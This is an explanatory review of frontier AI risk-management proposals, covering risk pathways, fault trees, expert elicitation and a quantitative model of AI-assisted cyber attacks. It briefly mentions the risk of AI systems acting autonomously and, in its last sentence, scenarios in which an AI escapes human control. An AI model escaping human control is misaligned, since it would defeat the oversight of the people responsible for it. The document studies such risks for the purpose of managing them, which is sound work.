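# Risk pathways and expert elicitation in proposals for frontier AI risk management

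## What problem do these proposals address?

Risk modelling means working out how a technology could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers developed its main tools for nuclear reactors and aircraft. In the past few years a fairly small group of researchers, most of them outside the AI companies, has criticised what the companies do now and argued that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) should use the same tools. A developer would trace each possible harm step by step, from the person who wants to cause it and the model that helps them to the damage done. Experts would then estimate each step.

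### Capability thresholds

Most large developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle the most severe risks of its models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks go by different names but work in much the same way. The company names a capability that would worry it, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability and adds safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks and safeguards on deployment in all twelve. The dangers that the frameworks most often cover are biological weapons, cyber attack and automated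 AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, concentrates on three areas of capability. According to METR, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber security. Because of this and a separate incident involving the company Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run and tightened security and monitoring. The announcement describes the safeguards in some detail, including the computing power used for monitoring (roughly a fifth of the computing it covers), but does not estimate how many attacks the model might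 make possible or how much harm they would do.

### The critics

Most of the proposals come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, laid out a complete procedure for developers, which includes a three-part search for risks. Three papers followed in December 2025. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, dealt with the concepts and with lessons from five other industries. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, described a six-step method for producing numbers, and Barrett et al. (December 2025) applied it to cyber attack. Outside SaferAI, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear industry's methods to AI, with more emphasis on a systematic search for hazards,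 and Chin proposed a way of mapping the routes to catastrophe without numbers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, surveyed the wider field and concluded that the safety practices now emerging often fit badly with established risk management, and may undermine it. (Papadatos, of SaferAI, is a co-author there too, so the agreement is not wholly independent.)

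*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cyber security, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, states that there is no consensus on what state-of-the-art AI risk modelling is. The claim comes from a working paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, not from a vote of the participants. The workshop discussion supports it, though, because participants left open such basic questions as what kind of diagram should represent the route to a harm and how detailed it should be. The lack of consensus matters in practice because the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. The report also compares two leading proposals, SaferAI's method and one that uses Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities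 depend on one another). Its authors include people who worked on each proposal, so it is best read as the field's own account of its difficulties, not as an outside review.

### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Murray and colleagues begin by objecting that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, when a capability is only the source of a risk. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, but the companies treat it as the result. Whether a capable model leads to harm also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and how strong the target's defences are. The scores also have weaknesses, since one benchmark may reflect several abilities at once, and two capabilities that look tolerable separately may be dangerous together.

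A company also can't judge from a capability threshold whether its safeguards are enough. To do that, it would have to state how much risk it accepts. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had set such a limit. Each company's risk tolerance was therefore only implied by its choice of safeguards, and outsiders could hardly work out what it was.

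This criticism can be overstated, because some companies already analyse risk pathways. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, sets thresholds by first analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Meta publishes concrete threat scenarios. What is mostly missing is an estimate of how likely each path is. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the assessment of these risks is still young. This argument has some merit, since a company can test today whether a model solves a set of hacking tasks, but nobody can directly measure the damage the model will do next year.

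Anthropic has since moved some way towards the critics. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but also commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and then the overall level of risk. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) says the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy itself promises only the company's reasoning and conclusions about risk levels, which need not include a probability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analysts at the research institute GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rest largely on what the company says about itself.

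### Who decides what is on the list

The critics also object that companies don't identify risks systematically, which Campos and colleagues counted among the frameworks' main deficiencies. The most detailed evidence comes from their colleagues at SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. On risk identification, the median score was 16%, and the best company, OpenAI, reached 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of danger, and most give no reason for choosing those and leaving out others. Cohere does explain why it leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously, but its reason is that studies of this risk are methodologically immature, which doesn't justify ignoring it. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk that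 nobody has named yet.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. The graders took their criteria from Campos and colleagues, so they measured the companies against the standard of their own organisation, SaferAI, which had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall. They graded only the companies' frameworks, not their conduct or research papers. Anthropic, for example, got no credit for describing open-ended red teaming (testing a model for dangers without restricting the search to known categories) in a 2022 paper. The graders also used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. The 2026 version requires the company to state its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. This partly meets the objection, but criteria for choosing among known threats don't help find unknown ones. Even so, strict marking alone is unlikely to explain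 why twelve companies scored at or near zero on the same point.

### Hazards, scenarios and pathways

The critics want hazards, risk scenarios and risk pathways spelled out in place of a bare threshold. Suppose a language model can write convincing business emails in any language. That ability is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, although most people will use it for honest purposes. A *risk scenario* is one specific story of harm, with an actor, a target and a means. For example, a criminal group uses the model to pose as a supplier and asks a mid-sized company to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The *risk pathway* is the ordered series of steps from the hazard to the harm. In this example, the group sends the email, the company's filter lets it through, an employee believes it and pays, and the bank fails to get the money back.

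*Risk identification* means finding and describing hazards and the ways they could cause harm. *Risk estimation* means judging how likely and how severe each identified harm is. Ziosi and colleagues explain that international risk management standards also separate the two, and call the later stage *risk analysis*.

To illustrate the estimation with invented numbers, suppose criminals try this fraud 100 times a year without any help from AI. The filter misses one email in five, employees act on one in twenty of those that get through, and the bank fails to recover half of the payments. That gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 successful frauds a year. If each costs $200,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, which is the *baseline*. If access to the model doubles both the criminals' chance of passing the filter and their chance of convincing the employee, the expected loss rises to $400,000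 a year. The *uplift*, the change from the baseline, is $300,000 a year.

But suppose companies also start phoning their suppliers before changing any bank details, so that employees pay out on only one in 200 of the emails that reach them. The expected loss drops to $20,000, well below what it was before the criminals had AI. The model's capabilities and its score on a test of persuasive writing haven't changed, so a capability threshold would treat the two situations alike.

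This arithmetic cannot reveal a scenario that the analysts left out, so a method can be good at estimating risks but bad at identifying them. For example, the same AI model might also be able to hold a phone conversation in the voice of the company's director. If the analysts haven't thought of that, they won't estimate how often it works, and it will add nothing to the total. The estimate for email fraud could match the crime statistics and every expert's opinion and still cover only a small part of the harm the model will cause. Collecting more data on emails would not help, and neither would a wide margin of error if it reflects doubt only about the steps in the risk model.

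The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has the opposite problem. It catalogues a very large number of risks but doesn't show a company which of them to spend money on. Touzet and colleagues therefore want both scenarios, which are needed for a full picture of the risk, and estimates, which are needed for decisions about trade-offs. Even a method that has both can miss risks if it starts from a short list drawn up beforehand.

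### Fault trees, event trees and expert judgement

One of the two standard ways engineers draw a pathway is a *fault tree*, which starts from the bad outcome and works back to its causes. If the outcome is "the company pays a fraudster", a false request must reach an employee, *and* the employee must believe it, *and* no later check may stop the payment. The request can reach the employee because the filter misses it *or* because the criminals have broken into the supplier's real email account. An analyst can use the tree to identify the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets. There are two here, one for each way the request can arrive, and both include the missing final check, so a phone call to the supplier blocks both.

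An *event tree* works forward from a first event. After the criminals send their emails, the tree splits on whether the filter stops them. If it doesn't, the tree splits on whether the employee pays, and if the employee pays, on whether the bank recovers the money. Each path ends in an outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that outcome. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to lay out the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard to show how it could fail.

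The first large-scale use of this combination was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at nuclear power plants. Jackson and colleagues say the study showed that analysts could split a complex failure into smaller, observable events, give each a probability and combine those probabilities into an estimate for the whole failure. They name the study as a particular inspiration for work on AI.

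Drawing a tree can help people identify some risks. Working backwards from the payment might well reveal the supplier's hacked account, which nobody had listed. But someone must first name the outcome at the top of the tree or the event at its start. That is reasonable to ask for a reactor, whose components are well understood. Jackson and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable for a general-purpose model, which works in open-ended settings and whose inner workings are opaque. Attackers, unlike reactor valves, also learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that criminals can use what they learn from a hundred failed phishing attempts in the next one, so a calculation that treats every attempt as independent and identical will understate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

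Estimating probabilities is also difficult, because an industry with few accidents has few accident statistics. The nuclear industry has long used expert judgement to fill this gap. Frontier AI has even less of a record, since the catastrophes in question have not happened. The *Delphi method* is one structured way to collect expert judgement. Experts make numerical estimates, receive feedback on how the group answered and estimate again, in repeated rounds. SaferAI's panels use a modified version, the IDEA protocol. Campos and colleagues suggest that a Delphi panel could be asked which cyber security task a language model would have to succeed at to raise a criminal group's odds of deploying malware inside a large listed company by ten percentage points. A panel can work with a question this precise, but somebody has to identify the harm first.

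## How does SaferAI's framework tell a developer to look for risks?

Campos and colleagues make the developer responsible for identifying harms and divide the work into three tasks. The developer collects the risks that researchers have already described, searches its own model for risks that nobody has described, and then works out step by step how each risk could lead to harm. It makes estimates only after completing these tasks.

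### Known risks and the exclusion rule

A developer begins with published lists of risks. Campos and colleagues suggest the AI Risk Repository and a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by researchers at Google DeepMind. Safety engineers use such lists because they assume that people forget things. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) provides a catalogue that developers can use as a checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues expect it to make overlooking a risk much less likely, but they warn that it is not exhaustive.

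In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from other industries, Koessler and Schuett (2023) expect any taxonomy to miss some risks. They advise companies to keep at least two taxonomies of catastrophic risks and review them regularly. A taxonomy can occasionally reveal a risk that nobody had listed. One scheme they discuss sorts global catastrophes by which system fails, how the failure spreads and why nobody prevents it. The original description of the scheme mentions only weapons as a catastrophic risk from AI, but Koessler and Schuett combine its categories to identify another, a food supply that breaks down because people trusted automated systems too much.

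Campos and colleagues let a developer leave a listed risk out of the assessment only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the developer's model. The developer must also justify and document the decision. A company whose model produces only text can easily justify leaving out voice imitation, at least until it adds speech. Showing that scientists agree a risk is negligible is much harder, and Campos and colleagues don't say who decides whether such agreement exists.

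In practice that leaves the decision with the developer, which has a reason to keep the list short because every risk on it costs money to model and monitor. Stelling and colleagues partly addressed this when they turned the rule into a criterion for grading companies. They accept a justification based on the academic literature or scientific consensus, on the company's own threat model if the company is open about it, or on named outside experts and their reasons. This is more practical than the original rule but weaker, because a company's own analysis can now replace scientific agreement.

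Read strictly, the original rule allows very few exclusions. Ziosi and colleagues find that the field has no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. Without a consensus, a developer can't show that experts agree a serious risk is negligible, so even a little-studied risk stays in. Cohere's argument about immature studies of autonomous AI would not justify an exclusion. OpenAI and Meta use criteria that lead to nearly the opposite result. According to Stelling and colleagues, they require, among other conditions, that a risk be measurable, so a company could drop a risk because nobody has yet worked out how to measure it.

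The rule doesn't help with a risk that nobody has studied. A developer would have no grounds for excluding it, since no scientist has called it negligible, but would never consider it because it doesn't appear in any taxonomy.

A developer can also neglect a risk without formally excluding it. Campos and colleagues tell developers to focus later modelling on the most severe and probable scenarios, and they don't require scientific agreement for that choice. A risk could stay on the list for years without anyone examining it closely. To make such neglect visible, Stelling and colleagues ask companies to publish the risk models they did not prioritise, along with their severity and probability scores.

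### Searching without a list

Campos and colleagues rely on open-ended red teaming to find risks that are missing from the literature. A conventional red team might check whether a model will write a fraudulent email. An open-ended team would also ask what the model can do that earlier models couldn't, and whether anyone could use those new abilities to cause harm. Both the company's staff and outside testers should do this, with suitable expertise and enough time, resources and access to the model. The company must also commit not to suppress or interfere with the outside testers' findings.

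Campos and colleagues require the testers to explore the model systematically but do not give a method. They recommend OpenAI's 2024 model card for GPT-4o as a foundation. They do not set a minimum number of testers or hours, or explain how to decide when a team has searched enough. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to describe the time and resources they give the team and explain why these are adequate. This lets outsiders judge the effort, but each company still sets its own standard.

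Older industries search for risks in a more regimented way. Ziosi and colleagues describe the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system. At a chemical plant, the team might ask what happens if there is no flow through a pipe, or more pressure than intended. This gives the team a record of what it has covered, which free exploration doesn't automatically provide. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers developed these techniques for bounded and predictable systems, which general-purpose models are not.

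Companies have shown some interest in open-ended searches. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which Stelling and colleagues quote, included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and described its list of categories as almost certainly incomplete. METR includes open-ended red teaming in a sample safety framework for developers, with a separate section on integrating the findings.

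### A model that learns from what it reads

Campos and colleagues give context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as an example of an unforeseen risk factor. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and assumes in its risk model that the danger comes from what the model learned in training. The developer therefore tests the model by asking questions without any reference material, and removes dangerous papers from the training data. These measures are reasonable while users can paste in only a few pages. But once the model can read hundreds of pages at a time, a user can supply the missing papers, and the model can use them to help.

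As an invented example, suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model correctly answers 50 out of 100 expert questions. The model answers 20 correctly from memory, which looks safe. Given the right documents, it answers 70 without any further training, but the developer would still record a score of 20 if it kept testing the model without them.

Campos and colleagues say only that the developer must revise the risk model and the assessment. In this case, the pathway needs a new step in which the user obtains the documents, and the probability of that step depends on whether the documents are public. The test has to include reference material. Filtering the training data, which the developer had counted as a safeguard, now protects less than the risk model assumed. The company might also have to start checking what users upload.

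The discovery is a new pathway to a known harm, since biological weapons were already on the list. Stelling and colleagues count both this and the discovery of a new domain of risk as identifying an unknown risk.

In a post announcing the framework, SaferAI gave another example, chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This makes models generally more capable, so its discovery would affect many risk models. Both examples rely on hindsight, since researchers already knew about long contexts and chain-of-thought when SaferAI published the framework. SaferAI presents them as examples of what a red team should catch, without reporting that one did.

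### Sorting the findings

A team that is free to report anything will probably report a lot, much of it trivial, so Campos and colleagues suggest triaging the findings in stages. Reviewers would look briefly at every finding, examine it more closely if it seems significant, and begin full risk modelling only after confirming that it is significant.

The extra analysis is meant for high-severity risks, but reviewers can't know how severe a new risk is until they have done some of that analysis. A hurried reviewer might, for example, see a longer context window as only a convenience for people with long documents. Having several stages helps because a weak suspicion can be enough for a finding to get a second look, provided the company sets a low enough threshold at the first stage.

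Campos and colleagues recommend fishbone diagrams for the early stages. Koessler and Schuett explain that the analyst writes an unwanted event at the "head" of the fish and draws "bones" for broad categories of causes, such as equipment, people and environment. Within each category, the analyst keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. If the event is a burst aircraft tyre, one cause under equipment might be mismatched tyres, which might be there because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

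In the long-context case, the head of the diagram might be "the model gives expert help that it could not give in our last test". An analyst who draws a bone for the user's input would soon consider the uploaded documents, but one who draws bones only for training data and model size could spend weeks looking for a dangerous paper that had slipped through the filter. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that an analyst who misses an important category will also miss the causes in it. They add that the diagrams can't represent feedback loops, such as competition between companies, and sometimes only organize what people already know. An analyst also needs an event to put at the head, so the diagram is better for explaining a problem that has already been found than for finding a new one.

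The developer then models the confirmed findings together with the risks from the literature. Campos and colleagues recommend the nuclear industry's combination of event trees and fault trees, and want each pathway broken into separate, measurable steps, such as a language model enabling a criminal group to find weaknesses in software. The developer should document its methods, the experts it involved and the scenarios it identified. Campos and colleagues treat risk modelling as the last part of identification and leave the estimates to the next stage, whereas in SaferAI's later work, Touzet and colleagues use the term for scenarios and estimates together.

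### Risk tolerance and paired thresholds

To decide whether the risks are acceptable, the developer needs a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability for a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that until then developers should set their own, consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

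Nobody can measure a yearly probability of damage in a laboratory, so the developer translates its risk tolerance into signals it can measure. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is indirect evidence of the risk, such as a score on a hacking benchmark. A *key control indicator* (KCI) measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often they stop attempts to misuse the model. The developer sets a KCI threshold for each KRI threshold, and if the model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold. In Campos and colleagues' fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cyber security tasks, must have a specified level of protection against theft. This is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

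The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so a developer that fixes any two has also fixed the third. In the invented email fraud example, 100 attempts a year cause an expected loss of $100,000 without AI and $400,000 with it. If the tolerance is $250,000 and criminals blocked by the safeguards carry on without AI, the safeguards have to block half of the attempts to use the model, because 50 attempts at $4,000 each and 50 at $1,000 each come to $250,000. If a more capable model would raise the loss to $800,000, the safeguards would have to block about 79% of attempts at the same tolerance.

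Now suppose a red team discovers that the model can also imitate the director's voice, and that this would cost victims another $200,000 a year. The developer is now far over its tolerance even though it meets both thresholds. After a significant finding, the developer therefore has to revise its thresholds as well as its risk models. Campos and colleagues say that a developer that can't reach the required KCI must pause development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice developers control those risks mainly by limiting what the model can do.

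Campos and colleagues also propose using the Delphi survey at this stage to estimate the steps in a scenario and choose tasks for a benchmark, so that a benchmark score is meaningful outside the laboratory. The panel meets after a hazard has been identified in the literature or by the red team and the developer has written the scenario, so it does not look for risks itself.

Koessler and Schuett make the same division and class the Delphi method as a technique for analysing risks, not identifying them. But the boundary is not strict. They also suggest asking a panel, before a company trains a model, which dangerous capabilities might emerge. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards accept expert elicitation as an open-ended way to identify risks. Panellists also give reasons for their estimates, and in doing so might well mention a route to harm that the developer had missed.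 Campos and colleagues include no step for collecting such remarks.

### Before, during and after training

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Before then, a company can study known risks, build risk models and set its tolerance and thresholds. It can also predict which thresholds the model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. Starting early leaves time for slow work such as tightening security, and it avoids the commercial pressure that builds before a release.

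During training, the developer measures the KRIs and carries out the open-ended red teaming. After release, it continues to monitor both kinds of indicator and watches for real incidents and for new tools or prompting techniques that make the model more capable. Throughout, it keeps a risk register that records who is responsible for each risk, how large the risk is before and after safeguards, and what the developer plans to do about it.

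Under this schedule, the search for unknown risks comes late because the team needs a model to test. Unexpected findings therefore arrive when little time is left to deal with them. A discovery shortly before release might require security measures that take months, when the company is most eager to launch. Red teaming earlier models would help, though it might not reveal abilities that appear only in the final one.

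Campos and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They say the field still lacks a detailed understanding of how AI could cause harm in the real world, which developers need to choose sensible thresholds. Current methods also can't rigorously show that meeting a KCI threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance. For highly capable models, developers would need positive evidence of safety, and as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated how to provide strong guarantees for large language models.

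SaferAI adds in its post that the framework is deliberately not "fully adequate", because the thresholds should depend on both what a model can do and how a company deploys it, including how many copies can run. SaferAI left deployment out of the thresholds to keep the framework simple and achievable given what companies do now.

Ziosi and colleagues list the search for unknown risks as an open problem, and ask how developers can identify risks that arise from complex interactions and that existing techniques capture poorly. For instance, a red team that tests a single model is unlikely to discover what happens when many companies' models interact. Campos and colleagues don't include the search for unknown risks among the main gaps.

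## How is a harm broken into actors, targets and steps?

Campos and colleagues want developers to split each pathway into measurable steps, but they give only brief examples of how to do it. Murray and colleagues worked the idea out in more detail. In the first three of their six steps, analysts choose which scenarios to model, break each one into quantities and probabilities, and estimate the baseline. The other three steps add the effect of AI and rely on expert panels. Barrett et al. (December 2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. They published the full baseline for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. (Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment for unlocking it.)

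### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The analysts first choose an area of risk and a unit of harm. For cyber attack, Barrett et al. count economic damage in US dollars and leave out psychological and physical harm, which keeps the scenarios comparable. They describe each attack by who carries it out (the actor), who suffers it (the target) and what type of attack it is (the vector). They don't list the attacker's intent separately because it follows from the actor and the vector, and they treat the strength of the defences as part of the target.

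Murray and colleagues prefer to take the categories from existing lists so that other people can repeat the work. For actors they use the operational capacity (OC) scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attack is carried out by an amateur over several days with up to $1,000. OC3 is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. For targets they use American and British government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as health care and energy. For vectors they use seven categories, including phishing and malware, from Google DeepMind researchers who studied attempts to use AI in real attacks.

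Crossing these lists gives 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues don't show the calculation, but multiplying five levels of actor by the sixteen sectors on the American list and seven vectors gives that number.

The 560 attacks are too many to model in detail, so the analysts prune the list. Murray and colleagues favour attacks that have been common in the past, though they add a few novel features for variety. They drop implausible combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target. They also look for scenarios in which a language model would make the attackers more skilled, let them do more in the same time, or make a new kind of attack possible. Barrett et al. use similar rules and also remove near-duplicates, but they don't mention new kinds of attack in their published rules. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that favouring common attacks biases the selection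 against unfamiliar ones.

The list of vectors also needed changing. Phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack, and the damage depends on what the attackers do next. Barrett et al. therefore defined complete attacks with the help of cyber security experts. Four experts helped them refine the selection over several rounds, which left nine scenarios:

1. An amateur (OC1) uses phishing to get into a small company's email and redirects the payment of a genuine invoice.
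2. One to three criminals (OC2) buy stolen login details, copy private data from an organisation such as a clinic or law firm, and threaten to publish it.
3. A group of the same size (OC2) steals login details through phishing and sells them to other criminals.
4. A criminal syndicate (OC3) floods the online services of a bank or retailer with traffic until they stop working, and may demand a ransom.
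5. A syndicate of about ten people (OC3) steals and encrypts the data of a small or medium-sized company, hoping for a ransom of around $100,000.
6. A similar syndicate (OC3) does the same to a large company, hoping for around $1 million.
7. One of the leading state hacking organisations (OC4) cuts off power to tens of thousands of customers of a regional electricity company.
8. An organisation of the same kind (OC4) attacks a much larger electricity company, and about a million customers lose power.
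9. The top cyber unit of a leading state (OC5) steals designs from a large aerospace and weapons contractor, using malware that keeps rewriting parts of itself.

The two ransomware scenarios form a pair, as do the two attacks on electricity companies, because Barrett et al. wanted to find out whether AI lets attackers move on to larger and better-defended targets.

It is hard to say how much of the total risk these nine scenarios represent. Six of them concern targets with a lot of money or data. None concerns transport or the emergency services, although these were one of Barrett et al.'s four groups of targets. Murray and colleagues say they had to sacrifice breadth because experts could only make credible estimates for very specific scenarios. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a method of this kind may in effect produce a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing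 two defences, but not for showing that an AI system is safe to release.

Real crimes also do not always fit within one scenario. In the third scenario, most of the damage happens after someone else buys the stolen login details. Barrett et al. modelled the theft in depth but estimated the later attack only roughly, and they considered only one use of the stolen details, a ransomware attack.

### The four factors

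Each risk model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Risk analysts usually work with three terms: how often a harmful event starts, how likely it is to be completed, and how much harm it does. Murray and colleagues split the first term in two because AI could affect the parts differently. It might tempt new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster.

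Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups each attempt 5 attacks a year. Each attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, and it costs the victim $1 million if all three succeed. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1, so about 10 of the 100 attempted attacks succeed and the expected damage is $10 million a year.

The groups then start using an AI model that raises the last two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.4. The overall probability of success becomes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224, and the expected annual damage rises to $22.4 million, an uplift of $12.4 million. The two probabilities have seen relative increases of 40% and 60%, which together more than double the expected damage. If five more groups also take up this crime because of the model, the expected damage reaches $28 million.

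The formula works only if analysts count attempts consistently. One source that Barrett et al. consulted put the number of attempted ransomware attacks in 2022 at 493 million. By their estimate, that would be about 160,000 attempts a year for each person in the ransomware business, so the source probably counted every phishing email or automated scan. Barrett et al. start counting only when the attackers have picked a vulnerable target and try to break in. Either definition can lead to the right total if the probability of success is based on the same one. An analyst who took the number of attempts from one source and the success rate from another could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

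### Attack tactics as steps

Barrett et al. divide up the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. The catalogue has 14 *tactics*, which are goals an attacker wants to achieve, including "initial access" (getting into a network), "lateral movement" (spreading from one machine to others) and "exfiltration" (getting stolen data out). Under each tactic it lists *techniques*, the specific methods for achieving that goal.

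Security analysts often instead draw an attack tree, which shows the possible routes through a particular network. Barrett et al. decided against using one because no single network can represent thousands of different companies. There is also little data on specific networks, and the experts would have had too many probabilities to estimate.

A tactic becomes a step in the risk model only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. Eleven of the fourteen tactics are steps in the risk model for ransomware against smaller companies. Barrett et al. leave out "persistence" (keeping access over a long period) because a fast attack can do without it. They also leave out "defence evasion", although they consider it essential. An attacker who gets caught will fail at one of the other steps, so a separate step for evasion would count the same failure twice. Two preparatory tactics stay in the risk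 model with a probability of about 100%, since a group that can't prepare an attack never attempts one.

Analysts could divide steps almost indefinitely, so Murray and colleagues have rules for when to stop. They keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the risk model captures every way that AI might help. They avoid adding steps that the attacker doesn't need, that repeat an earlier way of failing, or whose outcome would send the attack down a different route. They also leave a step whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than estimating it as one. This usually happens when there is data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

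Barrett et al. apply similar rules when deciding whether to divide a tactic into techniques. They divide it only where AI would help with some techniques more than others, and they include only the essential ones. They don't divide a tactic that nearly always succeeds, because dividing it would hardly change the result. For state attackers, whose methods are often secret, they mostly stay with the broader tactics to avoid speculation. In the ransomware example, they divide only the last tactic, "impact". They separate the ransom negotiation from the encryption because a language model might be much more useful for persuading the victim than for locking the files.

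This keeps the risk model small but makes some of the questions harder to answer. Attackers may move from machine to machine many times in one attack, and the expert has to give a single probability that covers all of these moves. The model also allows each tactic only to succeed or fail, while real attacks can partly succeed. One expert who reviewed the ransomware example said that criminals can often extort money after stealing about 60% of the data they wanted.

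### Estimating the baseline

For the baseline, Barrett et al. assume that any AI the attackers have can't solve even the easiest benchmark task later used to measure uplift. They take most of their figures from the two or three years before the study, when they believe criminals were not yet using AI widely. Their sources are government agencies, the police, security companies, consultancies, the specialist press and case studies of past attacks.

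These sources rarely contain the exact number an analyst needs. To estimate the number of actors in the smaller-company ransomware scenario, Barrett et al. start with about 700 "affiliates", individuals or groups who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. This figure is partly a guess, based on the known size of one large operation. They assume that about 200 of the affiliates are ten-person groups at the OC3 level, that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in by the route specified in the scenario. That leaves 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29, or about 9 groups, which they round to 10, with a range of 1 to 40.

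The sources disagree about the share of attackers who both steal and encrypt data. One reported a second form of extortion in 41% of attacks, while others found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, some of which may not have involved encryption. Barrett et al. chose 40% because the first source was the easiest to use directly. If the right figure were 90%, there would be about 21 groups instead of 9, and the expected damage would more than double, though the stated range is wide enough to include this.

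Barrett et al. estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways. Based on how long an attack takes, they estimated that a group could make about 150 a year. Working back from known successes, they got 350. They also assumed that a group needs about one paid ransom a month to keep going, which would take 400 attempts. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving more weight to the estimate based on working time.

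The agreement between 350 and 400 offers limited reassurance because both calculations assume that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, a figure from the same risk model. The 350 also depends on an estimate that ten people each succeed three to four times a year. Some of the data behind that estimate counts successes per affiliate, and an affiliate may be a whole group, so the result could be several times too high.

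One expert reviews each baseline, and Barrett et al. usually accepted the expert's proposed changes. They acknowledge that a reviewer who sees finished numbers may adjust them too little.

Murray and colleagues tested the review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. They raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested about 60%. They raised another from 70% to 90%, which the expert thought "a little high". They cut the third from 90% to 25%, and the expert replied that this step wouldn't be much of an obstacle to the attackers. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works, at least for cyber attack. But the test used only one expert, who knew in advance that some of the numbers might be false. The expert's objections to the two inflated numbers were also fairly mild, so a reviewer could easily miss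 a smaller error.

Better data might not become available. Attackers seldom report their failures, and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputation or never notice them. Jackson and colleagues add that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. They also expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find as attackers build AI into their normal work. Researchers might then have to recruit people, give AI to only some of them and compare how they do. Murray and colleagues note that no baseline exists for scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes human control.

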